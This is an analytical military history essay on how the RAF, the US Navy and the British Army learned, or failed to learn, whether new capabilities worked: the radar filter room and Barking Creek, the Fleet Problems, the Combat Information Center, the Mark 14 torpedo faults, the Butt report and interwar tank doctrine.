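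Scientists from Bawdsey tried to find where the work was going wrong. In 1938 one team arranged test flights, compared the filter room's tracks with the radar reports and worked out how inaccurate each station's directions were. The team also found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the screens better than the scientists did. A second team watched the controllers during exercises and recommended changes, and the RAF made most of them at once. A. P. Rowe, a senior official at Bawdsey, seems to have been the first to call such work operational research.

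Dowding was impressed enough to ask for a permanent team at his headquarters in 1939. From that October, the team analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. When mass raids overloaded the network in 1940, the scientists tested the operators, tellers and plotters to find the slowest link, and recommended dividing the filter room's work among the groups. Fighter Command did so at the end of the year, according to a later despatch in The London Gazette. Bomber Command didn't get its own research section until September 1941, just after the Butt report showed how few of its crews were bombing anywhere near their targets.

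### Barking Creek

Three days into the war, the system sent British fighters to attack each other. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) reconstructs the morning from squadron records and a survivor's statement. At about 6.15 on 6 September 1939, a searchlight crew on the Essex coast heard an aircraft, probably a Dutch airliner, above the fog. The RAF sent up twelve Hurricanes to investigate.

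The radar station at Canewdon, near Southend, was meant to ignore echoes from inland, but the equipment that did this had failed. Hurricanes behind the station therefore appeared on the screen as enemy aircraft approaching from the east. The RAF sent up more fighters to meet them, and these also appeared as enemies, until 116 aircraft were in the air. Spitfires of 74 Squadron came across two Hurricanes flying a little way behind the rest of their squadron and opened fire, killing Pilot Officer Montagu Hulton-Harrop, the first British fighter pilot to die in the war. RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1939* also names the fault at Canewdon, which staff there did not discover until a week later.

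The Biggin Hill trials could hardly have exposed this, because everyone knew which aircraft was playing the bomber. The early runs also used no radar, so no faulty station could make a friendly fighter look like an enemy. The RAF did know identification was a problem. Officers had discussed it in 1937, Bawdsey had the beginnings of a solution, and two days before the shooting, 74 Squadron had taken off to intercept a raid that turned out to be friendly. But nobody had yet seen how one mistaken track could produce a dozen more once controllers began to respond to it.

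A court martial acquitted the two Spitfire pilots who had opened fire. Their flight leader, Adolph Malan, testified that he had cancelled his order to attack, but none of his pilots had heard him do so. Black suggests that Malan's voice may have been cut off because his radio was sending the signal that let the controller track the fighters. The signal lasted fourteen seconds in each minute, so a short message sent at random had about a one-in-four chance of being lost. The explanation is possible but not especially likely, and Black does not establish that Malan's aircraft carried the tracking device.

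After the shooting, the RAF improved recognition training for pilots and ground staff, and radar operators got better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An electrical device that gave British aircraft a distinctive radar echo became generally available during 1940. Engineers were already working on it before the shooting and were well behind schedule, so it is hard to say how much the accident sped up their work.

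Other gaps took longer to close. At the planning meeting for the trials in August 1936, Dowding wanted experiments with searchlights kept separate from the daylight runs, and in April 1937 officers were still reluctant to try interceptions at night. They hoped that searchlights would make day fighters effective after dark, but this hope "proved vain", according to another Fighter Command despatch in The London Gazette. A controller could bring a pilot within a few miles of a bomber, but at night the pilot could not see it. Wood also notes that nobody had organised a proper rescue service for pilots who came down in the sea, and that single-seat fighters did not even carry dinghies.

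### The US Navy's rehearsals

The US Navy tried to learn about aircraft carriers in a similar way, but on a much larger scale. Between 1923 and 1940 it held exercises called Fleet Problems, in which opposing forces manoeuvred against each other and umpires ruled on the damage. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) describes each of them. Officers at the Naval War College in Rhode Island also fought imaginary battles with model ships. These games could include ships the navy had not yet built, and officers could replay them with different tactics. But the games could not show how long a tired crew would take to clear a damaged plane off a deck.

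The first Fleet Problem took place before the navy had a carrier ready. According to the U.S. Navy, fifteen imaginary aircraft "successfully" bombed the spillway of the Gatun Dam, on which the Panama Canal depended. USS *Langley*, a converted coal ship and the navy's first carrier, joined the exercises in March 1925. Patriots Point's *Centennial of Naval Aviation* says *Langley*'s planes scouted for the fleet, while Sea History (2022) says they had a limited defensive role. The planes did well enough for officers to recommend finishing the much larger *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as quickly as possible.

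Later that year Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the aircraft squadrons of the Battle Fleet, the navy's main force in the Pacific. He had come from the War College and was an outsider to aviation. According to Naval Gazing (2025), he opened with a lecture telling his pilots that they had no coordinated tactics and no idea what their force could do. He gave them a long list of questions, such as how best to launch a group of planes and how far apart to space them when searching for ships. He did not know the answers and expected the squadrons to find them by experiment.

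*Langley* had been operating about a dozen aircraft. Within roughly three years Reeves had raised the number to about forty, mainly by speeding up work on the deck. Crews had been lowering each plane out of the way after it landed, but they learned to park it at the forward end of the deck, behind a barrier, so that the next could land sooner. If each landing takes five minutes, twelve planes need an hour, but forty need more than three, and the last would probably run out of fuel. At a minute and a half each, all forty can land in an hour. A carrier's striking power therefore depended partly on deck drill, which the navy could learn in peacetime.

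Reeves could count planes and time landings, and the officers at Biggin Hill could measure the distance between a fighter and a bomber. The aircraft and crews produced those results. At the Gatun Dam, an umpire had to assume that the attackers would find the target, survive and hit it. The exercise was useful because it made officers think about an attack from the air, but it was not evidence that such an attack would work.

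The exercises also depended on opponents who were free to do something unexpected, and that freedom is easy to lose. The naval affairs site CIMSEC reports that Admiral Scott Swift, who revived the name Fleet Problem for a new series in the 2010s, found that American ships had not been practising against one another in realistic conditions. The original series ended before most of the fleet had radar, so crews had to work out how to use it during the war.

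### When the rules decide the result

Organisers sometimes knowingly rig an exercise. At the symposium where Wood gave his talk, Air Chief Marshal Christopher Foxley-Norris recalled writing a staff-college exercise about the Battle of Britain. After a week of applying the usual planning factors, he concluded that the Germans must win. His superior told him to fudge it, and according to Foxley-Norris, the college had used the fudged version ever since. It could teach students planning procedures but not why Britain had won.

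A rule that looks like ordinary good practice is harder to notice. In the early 1930s the US Army's Air Corps tested whether fighters could defend March Field, an airfield in California, against bombers. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the Air Corps Tactical School, later described what happened. The defenders took off in formal order. Small groups assembled over the airfield and joined into squadrons, which then circled until the group commander took off to lead them. By then the bombers had attacked and left. Only a few fighters at an outlying field, which took off as soon as the warning arrived, intercepted the bombers.

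Henry Arnold, by now a lieutenant colonel, had ordered the bombers to attack. He concluded that fighters would be ineffective in wartime. The exercise had shown only that fighters would be ineffective if they waited for their commander, and the few that did not wait were evidence against his conclusion.

Chennault was a fierce advocate of fighters, and DeGering takes the story from his memoirs, so it may be too neat. But the Air Corps got a better result when it changed the arrangements. At Fort Knox, Kentucky, in May 1933, soldiers at 69 observation posts telephoned in sightings, and the fighter commander radioed the latest positions to his pilots. Chennault claimed that they made a far greater percentage of interceptions than in any earlier exercise. He also listed the system's faults, including that the lines of posts were about 25 miles apart, so bombers could change course between them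 unnoticed.

British fighters did badly in exercises too, failing to intercept half of the bombers in daylight raids in the summer of 1934. Many American airmen already believed that nothing could stop a determined bombing attack, and the failures in their own exercises seemed to prove it. British officials blamed a lack of information, and within months the Air Ministry had set up Tizard's committee to look for a better means of warning. Missed interceptions are consistent with either explanation. At March Field, a second run in which every fighter took off on the first warning would have helped to distinguish between them.

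## How did ships' crews work out what to do with radar during the war?

Early in the Pacific war, an American warship with radar usually had one officer watching over the set. When an echo appeared, he told the bridge its direction, distance and time, and marked it on a plotting board on his knee. A retrospective in the navy's magazine CIC (1945) describes these beginnings. By the time it came out in November 1945, the same work on a cruiser occupied 27 people in a room of their own, which the navy called the Combat Information Center, or CIC.

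The officer needed the board because the early sets showed only where a target was at that moment. To find out where it was going, he had to plot at least two positions and measure the movement between them. If a ship was 12 miles due north at 20:00 and 10 miles due north at 20:06, it was closing at 20 knots. But if the officer's own ship was steaming north at 15 knots, the other ship was making only five. This was easy enough to work out with one contact and a steady course. With several contacts and a ship that kept turning, he needed plotting tables and helpers, and there was no space for either.

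### What the navy already knew

The US Navy had written guidance on radar before Pearl Harbor. By August 1941 it had a tentative doctrine for guiding fighters from carriers, and by October the Pacific Fleet had one for radar in general. Both came less than three years after the first sea trials and more than a year before the better-known fleet order of November 1942.

Both documents went into the United States Fleet's *Radar Bulletin No. 1* (1942), which headquarters issued on 9 March with a warning that it was not final doctrine. Much of it was practical. An operator needed at least 50 hours at the set before he began to be any good, and nobody could watch the screen properly for more than half an hour at a stretch. One ship took three or four minutes to search the whole horizon because the operator kept stopping to check echoes from friendly ships. In three minutes, an enemy destroyer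 closing at 40 knots would cover about 4,000 yards.

The bulletin also described methods used on individual ships. On the cruiser *Nashville*, a plotter marked the direction of each friendly ship on a roll of paper at every radar sweep and joined the marks into lines, so that an unfamiliar ship stood out. Another ship kept track of nearby aircraft with pegs in a board.

Crews had repeatedly tried to keep a full radar plot in the chart house or in flag plot, the room where an admiral's staff followed the battle. These attempts failed because of noise, confusion and delay, except for short periods when all other work in the room stopped. Headquarters concluded that ships needed a separate room for collecting reports from lookouts and other ships as well as from radar. The officer in charge would have to know tactics as well as radar. The navy was already providing such rooms in carriers, but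 most other ships would have to manage with the chart house or a space near it for the time being.

### The night of 12–13 November 1942

In August 1942 American marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, and captured an unfinished Japanese airfield. Japanese warships attacked at night, and they sank four Allied heavy cruisers in the first battle, off Savo Island. *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (Hone, 2017) describes how American admirals tried one formation after another. Rear Admiral Norman Scott drilled his ships in a single line, with cruisers in the middle and destroyers at both ends, and won a battle with this formation in October.

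A month later Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan had to stop a much stronger Japanese force from bombarding the airfield. He borrowed Scott's line but expected to fight in three groups, commanding the large cruisers at the centre himself. He had no time to drill his ships in this plan. The line ran into the Japanese formation in the dark and broke up. Callaghan's flagship, *San Francisco*, fought the battleship *Hiei* at point-blank range, and he died in the exchange. His captains lost track of one another and fought individually. But they saved the airfield, so Hone counts the night as a tactical disaster but an operational victory.

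Hone argues that radar and other sources could have given the captains a clear picture of the battle, but the captains had no way of putting the information together. Each was supposed to do it in his head while fighting his ship.

A made-up example shows how hard that was. Suppose a ship two miles ahead in the line radioed that an enemy was three miles off to its right. From the captain's bridge, that enemy would be 3.6 miles away and about 56 degrees off the bow, instead of 90. If a lookout reported a ship at 56 degrees, it was probably the same one, but a ship at 80 degrees might be a second enemy or an American ship that had left the line. Two forces approaching head-on at 20 knots each would close by about 1,350 yards a minute, so an answer that took two minutes to work out would be badly out of date.

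The crew of the destroyer *Fletcher*, the last ship in Callaghan's line, improvised a solution. Her executive officer (second-in-command), Lieutenant Commander Joseph Wylie, stood at the edge of the radar room and watched the displays. He worked out what was happening and described it to the weapons officers, whom he coached onto targets, and to the captain, William Cole, who no longer had to work it out himself. One night is not much of a test, though, and a ship at the back of the line may have had an easier time.

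### An order without a design

On 26 November 1942, less than two weeks after the battle, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, issued Tactical Bulletin 4TB-42. It required every ship to set up a centre to receive, assimilate and evaluate information from all available sources. The draft had called this a Combat Operations Center, but Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, changed "operations" to "information". Hone does not give King's reason, but the new name suits a room meant to inform the captain without taking over his command.

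In the order, Nimitz and his staff explained what the centre was for but left almost all of its design to the ships. Captains had to decide where to put it, who would work there and how reports would travel. Carrier captains had much more to copy than destroyer captains did, because the March bulletin had already suggested a staff for a carrier's radar room: a fighter director, plotting officers, three radiomen, one or two men to relay telephone messages, and a recorder.

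Captains kept much of this freedom. A later chapter of the Pacific Fleet's amphibious doctrine, *The Combat Information Center*, left each commanding officer to organise his own centre, on the grounds that a standard organisation for all ships was "not entirely feasible at present". It recommended 48 radar operators for a large amphibious command ship, 12 for an ordinary troop transport and three for a tank landing ship. Carriers needed the centre mainly to control aircraft, battleships needed it for gunnery, and transports used it to check whether waves of landing boats were heading for the right beach.

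Some experiments failed. In the U.S. Navy's *CIC Operations on a Night Carrier*, the crew of USS *Independence* reported installing a radar near the landing signal officer's platform to follow planes as they circled to land. The radar did not work properly because echoes from the sea hid too much at short range. A report like this could save another carrier from repeating the experiment.

Ships' crews shared their arrangements with one another and reported successes and failures. The historian Stephen Stein writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* that Nimitz's staff gathered and assessed these results, then circulated them with the results of their own experiments. Hone said in a talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library that the navy brought officers with effective methods back to Pearl Harbor to develop standard ones. One of them, Wylie, worked there with the staff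 of Rear Admiral Mahlon Tisdale, who commanded the fleet's destroyers. By late 1943, Wylie was running a school in the combat zone.

These comparisons seem to have rested on the judgement of experienced officers. Neither Hone nor Stein describes a trial in which two arrangements handled the same contacts. Such a trial would have been closer to the tests that scientists ran on the RAF's filter room. The navy's method was quick, but officers could easily have credited a ship's layout for results that were due to the skill of its crew.

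The centres took about a year to become reliable. Online study notes on Hone's *Learning War* (2018) list two disappointing night battles in the Solomons in the summer of 1943, at Kula Gulf and Kolombangara. That November, Captain Arleigh Burke's destroyers sank three Japanese destroyers off Cape St. George. Burke reported that the CICs had performed admirably and that "at no time was there confusion or lack of knowledge." But he had also met often with his captains and developed a new method of torpedo attack, so it is unclear how much the CICs contributed to the victory.

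### Why the evaluator had to know tactics

The most important new job was the evaluator's. In the model cruiser that CIC described in 1945, operators read the radars, plotters drew tracks, and liaison officers passed targets to the guns. The evaluator moved around the room, interpreted the information, and passed it to the captain with suggestions.

The United States Fleet's *CIC Manual*, which headquarters issued in July 1945, distinguished evaluation from what it called interpretation, meaning routine calculations such as a target's course and speed. Evaluation meant weighing all the information to judge what the enemy intended to do. A plotter could establish, for example, that a group of aircraft 40 miles away had turned and was now flying across the front of the fleet. The aircraft might have been going home, but the 1942 bulletin had warned that attackers often circled just out of sight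 so they could come in from the direction of the sun. An evaluator who knew this would want fighters between the fleet and the group before the group turned again.

Few of the people in the room had that knowledge. The seven officers who at one time staffed the CIC of the carrier *Wasp* were a meat salesman, an insurance salesman, a lawyer, a professor, a school principal, a forestry student and a new graduate. All were well trained in CIC work, but none had tactical qualifications. The navy therefore usually made the ship's executive officer the evaluator. CIC described this as a stopgap that might become doctrine. Executive officers knew how ships fought but had little time to learn the details of the room. The arrangement was as old as the idea itself, since Wylie had been *Fletcher*'s executive officer.

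The captain normally decided what to do with the information. But in a night attack by torpedo planes, there was hardly any time between detection and attack. For such cases, United States Fleet advised captains to issue general directives letting the CIC give certain orders itself. The CIC could then direct the gunnery radars to the most threatening planes and stop the guns if they endangered another American ship. The designers of Aegis, an automated ship defence system, later faced a similar shortage of time.

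### Schools and the standard manual

The first officers to work with shipboard radar learned by trial and error, but the navy was soon building ships too fast to train everyone that way. It doubled the size of its radar schools twice. According to the training section of United States Fleet's *CIC Manual*, officers and radar operators bound for new ships first trained individually, then practised together ashore as a complete combat information center (CIC) team before joining their ship. The navy was also preparing instructors to travel from ship to ship and help captains with their problems.

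The United States Fleet's *CIC Manual* came out on 7 July 1945, thirty-one months after Nimitz's order and less than six weeks before Japan announced its surrender. Its distribution list included 150 copies each for schools in Hollywood, Florida, and St. Simons, Georgia, and 300 for the Pacific Fleet's radar centre. The manual described the best methods known at the time, but its foreword stated that it "is not doctrine". The doctrine was a short passage in a separate fleet publication, which required United States Fleet ships from patrol frigates upwards, and large amphibious vessels, to have a CIC. Headquarters advised ships to follow the manual's methods so that they could work together, but expected the methods to change with new equipment and asked for suggestions.

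Dividing the rules this way was sensible because the requirement to have a centre could stay the same for years while procedures changed, so nobody had to rewrite the doctrine whenever a new radar arrived.

Some matters were still unsettled at the end of the war. Under the manual's heading on how the CIC should fit into the ship's administration, United States Fleet headquarters had marked one type of ship after another "pending decision". More seriously, the officers on deck often did not understand what radar could do, while those in the CIC did not understand what the deck officers needed. Headquarters considered this one of the main reasons ships were not getting the full benefit of their CICs, and it wanted the two groups to take turns at each other's work.

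### Was it the way the navy learned?

Hone argues that the combat information center (CIC) came out of a learning system. Nimitz gave every ship the same purpose, crews tried different ways of achieving it, and the fleet then spread the methods that worked. In his view, many parallel experiments found good methods faster than a single plan would have done. Hone traces this way of learning back well before the war. In 1913 Captain William Sims took command of a flotilla of torpedo craft in the Atlantic, where King served under him, and met his captains often to agree how they would act in battle.

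The CIC came only partly from the lessons of Guadalcanal, although Hone calls it a direct result of them. In its bulletin of March 1942, eight months before the battle, headquarters had already asked for a separate room, several sources of information and an officer who understood tactics. Guadalcanal made the need urgent, and Nimitz's order extended the idea to ships that had been waiting for suitable space. The experiments that followed were largely attempts to make a known idea work in a destroyer or a transport.

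Some of what headquarters knew came from the British. The bulletin drew on the experience of both fleets. It reported that British pilots failed to notice when ships pointed their guns towards enemy aircraft, even with the barrels painted white. It also warned of radar jamming, citing a German operation in the English Channel less than a month earlier. The advice that a radar plot should "filter" operators' reports sounds like the RAF's system too. British advice probably saved the Americans some painful lessons, especially in directing fighters. But the British examples in the bulletin are mostly about aircraft, gun ranges and jamming, and would have given little help to a captain in Callaghan's position.

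Better equipment is a stronger rival explanation. Stein credits radar technology, alongside the CIC and new tactical doctrine, with giving American ships a decisive advantage over the Japanese by mid-1943. Newer displays showed a map-like picture of the area around the ship, which removed some of the work of plotting. But although the CIC could not have worked without good radar, the radar did not produce it. American ships already had useful radar at Guadalcanal and could not exploit it, while Wylie's method needed only an officer in the right place. *War on the Waves*, in Military Strategy Magazine, similarly argues that institutional learning mattered as much as technology for American carriers.

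In 1942 admirals had to fight with whatever ships were available, and these had often never worked together. The Strategy Bridge review credits the arrival of more ships in 1943 with solving this problem. Hone gives more weight to PAC-10, the Pacific Fleet's tactical manual of June 1943, which let ships from different forces join up without exchanging long instructions. The two changes came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Stein regrets that Hone used few Japanese sources and left out the Atlantic, where the same navy was fighting submarines. The Atlantic would be a useful test because, if Hone is right, crews there should have learned about as quickly despite having a different enemy and different equipment.

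According to the study notes on *Learning War*, Hone argues that the navy's growth eventually damaged its ability to learn. In his account, the influx of new ships and people pushed the navy towards fixed procedures. Ships differed less, so there were fewer local experiments to learn from, and the postwar manuals kept the successful methods but lost much of the earlier flexibility. But the navy had good reasons to standardise. *Wasp*'s meat salesman needed a routine he could learn in a few months, and other ships needed to understand his reports.

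The navy's response to the kamikaze attacks that began in October 1944 suggests that it could still adapt late in the war, when it had large schools and standard training. It stationed picket ships to give early warning, installed new equipment so that destroyers could direct fighters, and improved its control of fighters at night. It is less clear whether crews or fleet staffs thought of these changes. If the staffs did, Hone could still be right that local experiment was declining.

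## Why do organisations fail to notice that a new capability is not working?

While the crews of American warships were learning to use radar, American submarines were fighting with a torpedo that often failed. The Mark 14, their newest torpedo when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, ran too deep, sometimes exploded before it reached the target and sometimes hit without exploding. The navy took 21 months to correct all three faults, although its submariners complained almost from the start. British bomber and tank forces also failed for a long time before anyone with enough authority acted on the evidence.

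### The Mark 14 torpedo

A submarine captain set a torpedo's depth before firing it, and a mechanism inside kept it at that depth by sensing water pressure. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, tested the Mark 14 for the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons department. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the bureau's official history of the war, designers had moved the mechanism towards the tail, where it no longer sensed the true pressure. Seawater pressure rises by about 0.44 pounds per square inch per foot, so a reading 4.4 pounds per square inch too low would send a torpedo ten feet too deep.

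The instrument that recorded depth during trials was also in the wrong place, and it made the same error as the depth control. Their readings matched, so torpedoes left Newport with logs showing that they ran at the right depth. The station sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as a check. When the holes showed a different depth from the recorder, the station trusted the recorder, because a net does not hang straight in a current.

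Practice firings also hid the fault. Practice torpedoes carried a head full of liquid, which they pumped out at the end of a run so that they would float. After the bureau increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, they no longer behaved like the heavier torpedoes used in war. In fleet exercises, crews set practice torpedoes to pass underneath the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody checked how far underneath they went.

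One clear warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off Coronado, California, malfunctioned, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the south-west Pacific, ordered his own tests. Off Albany, Australia, USS *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set to run at ten feet at a net 850 yards away, and it cut a hole 25 feet down, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* reports that the Pacific Fleet's submarines had by then fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. Admiral King, the head of the navy, directed his anger at the Bureau of Ordnance.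 On 1 August the bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 torpedo ran an average of ten feet deeper than its setting.

### How each fault hid the next

Once captains could allow for the depth error, they began to see a second fault. The torpedo's secret exploder, the Mark 6, was designed to set off the warhead in two ways. It was supposed to detect the distortion a steel ship causes in the earth's magnetic field and fire beneath the keel, where the hull had no armour. If the torpedo struck the ship instead, the impact was supposed to release a firing pin.

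Because torpedoes ran deeper than they were set to, the magnetic part of the exploder had been almost impossible to judge. Early in 1942 the bureau suggested setting torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel. Against a ship whose keel was 20 feet down, a captain would choose 30 feet and the torpedo would run at about 40, often too deep for the exploder to work or the explosion to do much harm. In other attacks, a captain who aimed at a ship's side might send the torpedo underneath by mistake, and the magnetic exploder would set it off there. The torpedo still did damage, so the depth fault went unnoticed.

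At the correct depth, torpedoes entered a ship's magnetic field from the side and could explode up to 50 feet short. This could look like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. The exploder also behaved differently around the world because, as the U.S. Naval Institute explains, the magnetic change it had to detect varied with latitude. Newport had run most of its tests at a single magnetic latitude.

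According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, many captains left port with the magnetic part of the exploder switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. This was sensible, but if a captain did not admit it, his results counted towards the record of a device he was not using. Admiral Nimitz finally ordered the Pacific Fleet to disable the magnetic part in June 1943, although *Torpedoes* dates the order to 24 July. In the south-west Pacific, Lockwood's successor, Ralph Christie, kept it in use until the following spring because he feared that the navy would otherwise abandon magnetic exploders for the rest of the war.

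Captains now depended on direct hits, which exposed the third fault. In older exploders, the firing pin moved in the torpedo's direction of travel, so a harder impact made the exploder more reliable. In the Mark 6, the pin moved at right angles to the direction of travel. A hard impact pressed the pin against its guides or bent them, and it then struck too slowly or too weakly. Newport had fitted a stronger spring in the late 1930s, but torpedoes then became faster. At 46 knots, a Mark 14 carried about 60 per cent more energy per pound than the older Mark 10 at 36 knots. The faults were worst when a torpedo hit the ship squarely, so a captain's best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

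On 24 July 1943 USS *Tinosa* found one of Japan's largest oil tankers and stopped it with two salvoes. *Tinosa*'s captain kept firing at the motionless ship. He fired 15 torpedoes in all and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. By that count, up to ten torpedoes were duds, though many accounts say 11. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where examiners found it in good condition. Within a month, USS *Haddock* had fired 11 torpedoes at another damaged tanker without an explosion.

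Lockwood, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had torpedoes fired into a cliff. His men also dropped warheads without explosive onto steel plates, probably from 90 feet. *Torpedoes* gives the height as 900 feet, which is probably a misprint, because a weight falling that far would land at more than 140 knots. A 90-foot fall gives about 45 knots, almost exactly the Mark 14's speed. These tests and the bureau's own firings at armour plate showed the same fault. The submariners made the pin lighter, the bureau combined it with a stronger spring, and the navy had corrected the fault by September 1943.

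Progress was hard to see because any one of several faults could spoil a shot. If each of three faults independently spoiled half of all well-aimed shots, only one shot in eight would work. Fixing the first fault would raise this to one in four, but a captain who still saw three of every four shots fail might reasonably doubt that the fault had been fixed.

### Why the bureau blamed the crews

The bureau had some good reasons to suspect the crews. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others using the same equipment in the same waters reported fewer than 10 per cent. About 40 per cent of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 pm and 6 am, when a captain could easily misjudge a target's course and speed.

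The fleet's statistics also misled it. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command reported more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, over 600 hits and only nine failures of the contact exploder. A captain who saw no explosion could not easily tell a dud from a miss, so most duds were probably recorded as misses. Captains joked that the bureau treated reports of duds as excuses for missing.

The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that several captains lost their commands for supposed incompetence or lack of aggression. Some may have deserved it, but the navy could not judge them fairly while it overrated their torpedoes.

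Weapons and Warfare says the real scandal was the refusal to check the faults promptly. That seems right about the depth error, which a net and a few torpedoes were enough to prove, but a little harsh about the contact pin, because the two earlier faults had partly hidden its defect. German torpedoes had similar faults to the American ones early in the war, and the U-boat commander Karl Dönitz called the methods used to test them "criminal", according to the Naval Submarine League.

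### The Butt report

By the summer of 1941, British bombers had been attacking Germany at night for more than a year. Their crews navigated mainly by compass, watch and whatever they could see of the ground, then reported after landing whether they had bombed the target. According to War History Online, the RAF told the cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted the crews' claims and asked his assistant David Bensusan-Butt, an economist, to check them. Some bombers carried a camera that photographed the ground by the light of a flash bomb at about the time of the attack. If the picture showed a recognisable river, wood or road, analysts could work out where the aircraft had been. Butt compared 633 of these photographs from June and July 1941 with the crews' claims.

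One in three of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon.

These figures leave out the roughly one-third of crews sent who did not claim to have attacked. Of every 900 bombers that took off, about 600 reported an attack, and about 200 of those came within five miles of the target. That is 22 per cent of all the bombers sent, which Butt rounded to one in five. War History Online mistakenly applies the one in five only to crews who reported success. If a third of the crews sent to the Ruhr also reported no attack, about 60 of every 900 bombers got within five miles of their targets there.

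Even five miles was a generous standard. A circle with that radius covers 79 square miles, and Butt pointed out that this was largely open country around most German towns. If those 200 aircraft had spread their bombs evenly over the circle, a factory half a mile square would have received less than one aircraft's load. Bombs probably fell somewhat more thickly near the centre, but not enough to make precise attacks on factories practical.

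Senior RAF officers disputed the statistics. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, argued that such poor bombing could not have caused the damage he believed his force had done. But the RAF had based its view of the damage partly on the crews' reports, which Butt was questioning. One of Peirse's subordinates objected that a photograph of somewhere else did not prove that a crew had missed. This was true of small errors, because the aircraft kept moving between dropping its bombs and taking the picture. But bombs dropped from 12,000 feet reach the ground in about 30 seconds, and a bomber flying at 180 mph takes 100 seconds to cover five miles, so this movement could not explain an error of five miles.

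The sample of some 600 photographs was large enough for the main result, since chance would shift a figure of one in three by about four percentage points either way. Unusually bad weather, or a poor choice of crews to carry the cameras, could have made a bigger difference, but that difference would have had to be extraordinary for the RAF's version to be right.

The air staff responded in September with a plan for a much larger force. The staff calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought this might win the war in six months. Churchill was sceptical. The plan assumed that the bombers could find the towns, which was the point in doubt.

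Besides setting up a research section, Bomber Command improved its methods. In March 1942 it began large-scale use of Gee, a system that let navigators fix their position from radio signals, and in August it formed a Pathfinder Force to find and mark targets for the other crews. Engineers had been working on Gee before Butt wrote his report, so the report doesn't account for all of the improvement. The government also changed the targets. In February 1942 it directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, which in practice meant bombing the built-up areas of cities, because these were large enough for crews to hit more often. Once the RAF had learned that its bombing was inaccurate, part of the response was to choose targets that needed less accuracy, with terrible consequences for the people who lived there.

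### When an army gives up what already works

Submariners could at least fall back on older torpedoes and deck guns. In *Military Magic*, a dissertation that went online in 2022, Kendrick Kuo considers forces that weakened their older capabilities before proving the new one.

Kuo argues that senior officers tend to gamble on a radical new method when their force's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink. Desperate to do more with less, they cut established methods to free resources for the new one. In war, they find that the new method cannot do the whole job. The enemy exploits the gaps left by the cuts, and units at the front have to relearn the old methods. Kuo compares three pairs of cases: British and German armour, the US Navy's and Air Force's preparations for strategic air war before Korea, and two American army reorganisations in the 1950s and 1960s. In October 2025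 he was still completing a book on the subject, according to George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025).

The British army fits the first part of the argument well. By the end of the First World War, it had learned to attack with infantry, artillery and tanks together. Within two years of the 1918 armistice, it shrank from about 3.5 million men to 350,000, while the empire it had to police grew to its largest size. In the 1920s, J. F. C. Fuller and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart proposed fast forces made up almost entirely of tanks, which would need fewer soldiers and, they thought, less money.

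The army tested the idea and got discouraging results. In a 1927 exercise, its new mechanised force was supposed to seize some high ground, but an infantry division marched through the night and got there first. A similar exercise the following year ended in stalemate. In 1934 a force of tanks and motorised infantry under George Lindsay lost to an ordinary infantry division, which blocked the force's retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

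Supporters of the tank explained the results away. They blamed the defeat in the 1934 exercise on Lindsay's leadership, and Liddell Hart had already complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns. He pointed out that an exercise could represent a gun with a flag, which cost almost nothing, but real armies did go on to buy the guns. By the start of the Second World War, a British armoured division had very little infantry of its own.

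In North Africa, German commanders repeatedly drew British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns. Infantry and artillery could have helped to suppress these guns. The British usually had more tanks but failed to relieve the port of Tobruk in June 1941 and suffered a severe defeat at Gazala a year later. They did better from July 1942. At the Second Battle of El Alamein that autumn, they attacked with massed artillery, well-rehearsed infantry and tanks in support, much as they had in 1918. Tuck (2023), summarising Kuo's case, describes the interwar doctrine as innovative but largely unsuited to the war the army had to fight.

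The most serious objection concerns timing. *The Great Doctrine Disaster* (Searle, 2023) argues that British armoured doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935. The army then suppressed a new manual on tank training, mechanised its cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps, and replaced a co-ordinated set of manuals with scattered pamphlets. *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932* (French, 2001) likewise finds that doctrine developed continuously through the 1920s.

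If Searle is right, Kuo's explanation is incomplete. The British army was short of money and men throughout the 1920s, so this shortage alone cannot explain why its doctrine went wrong after 1935. Better decisions that year might have avoided much of the trouble even if the army's commitments had stayed the same. But Searle also blames false assumptions about tank design, tactics and the future battlefield, and Kuo can point out that the idea of fighting with tanks almost alone was influential well before 1935. El Alamein doesn't show which of them is right, because by then the British had both better methods and far more men and tanks than their opponents.

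Kuo's warning against cutting an old capability too early is better supported. *Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) makes a related point from business research, that organisations good at exploring new ideas often become worse at routine work. Keeping the old method gives a force something to fall back on. It also gives the force something to compare the new method with, as the ordinary infantry division did in 1927.

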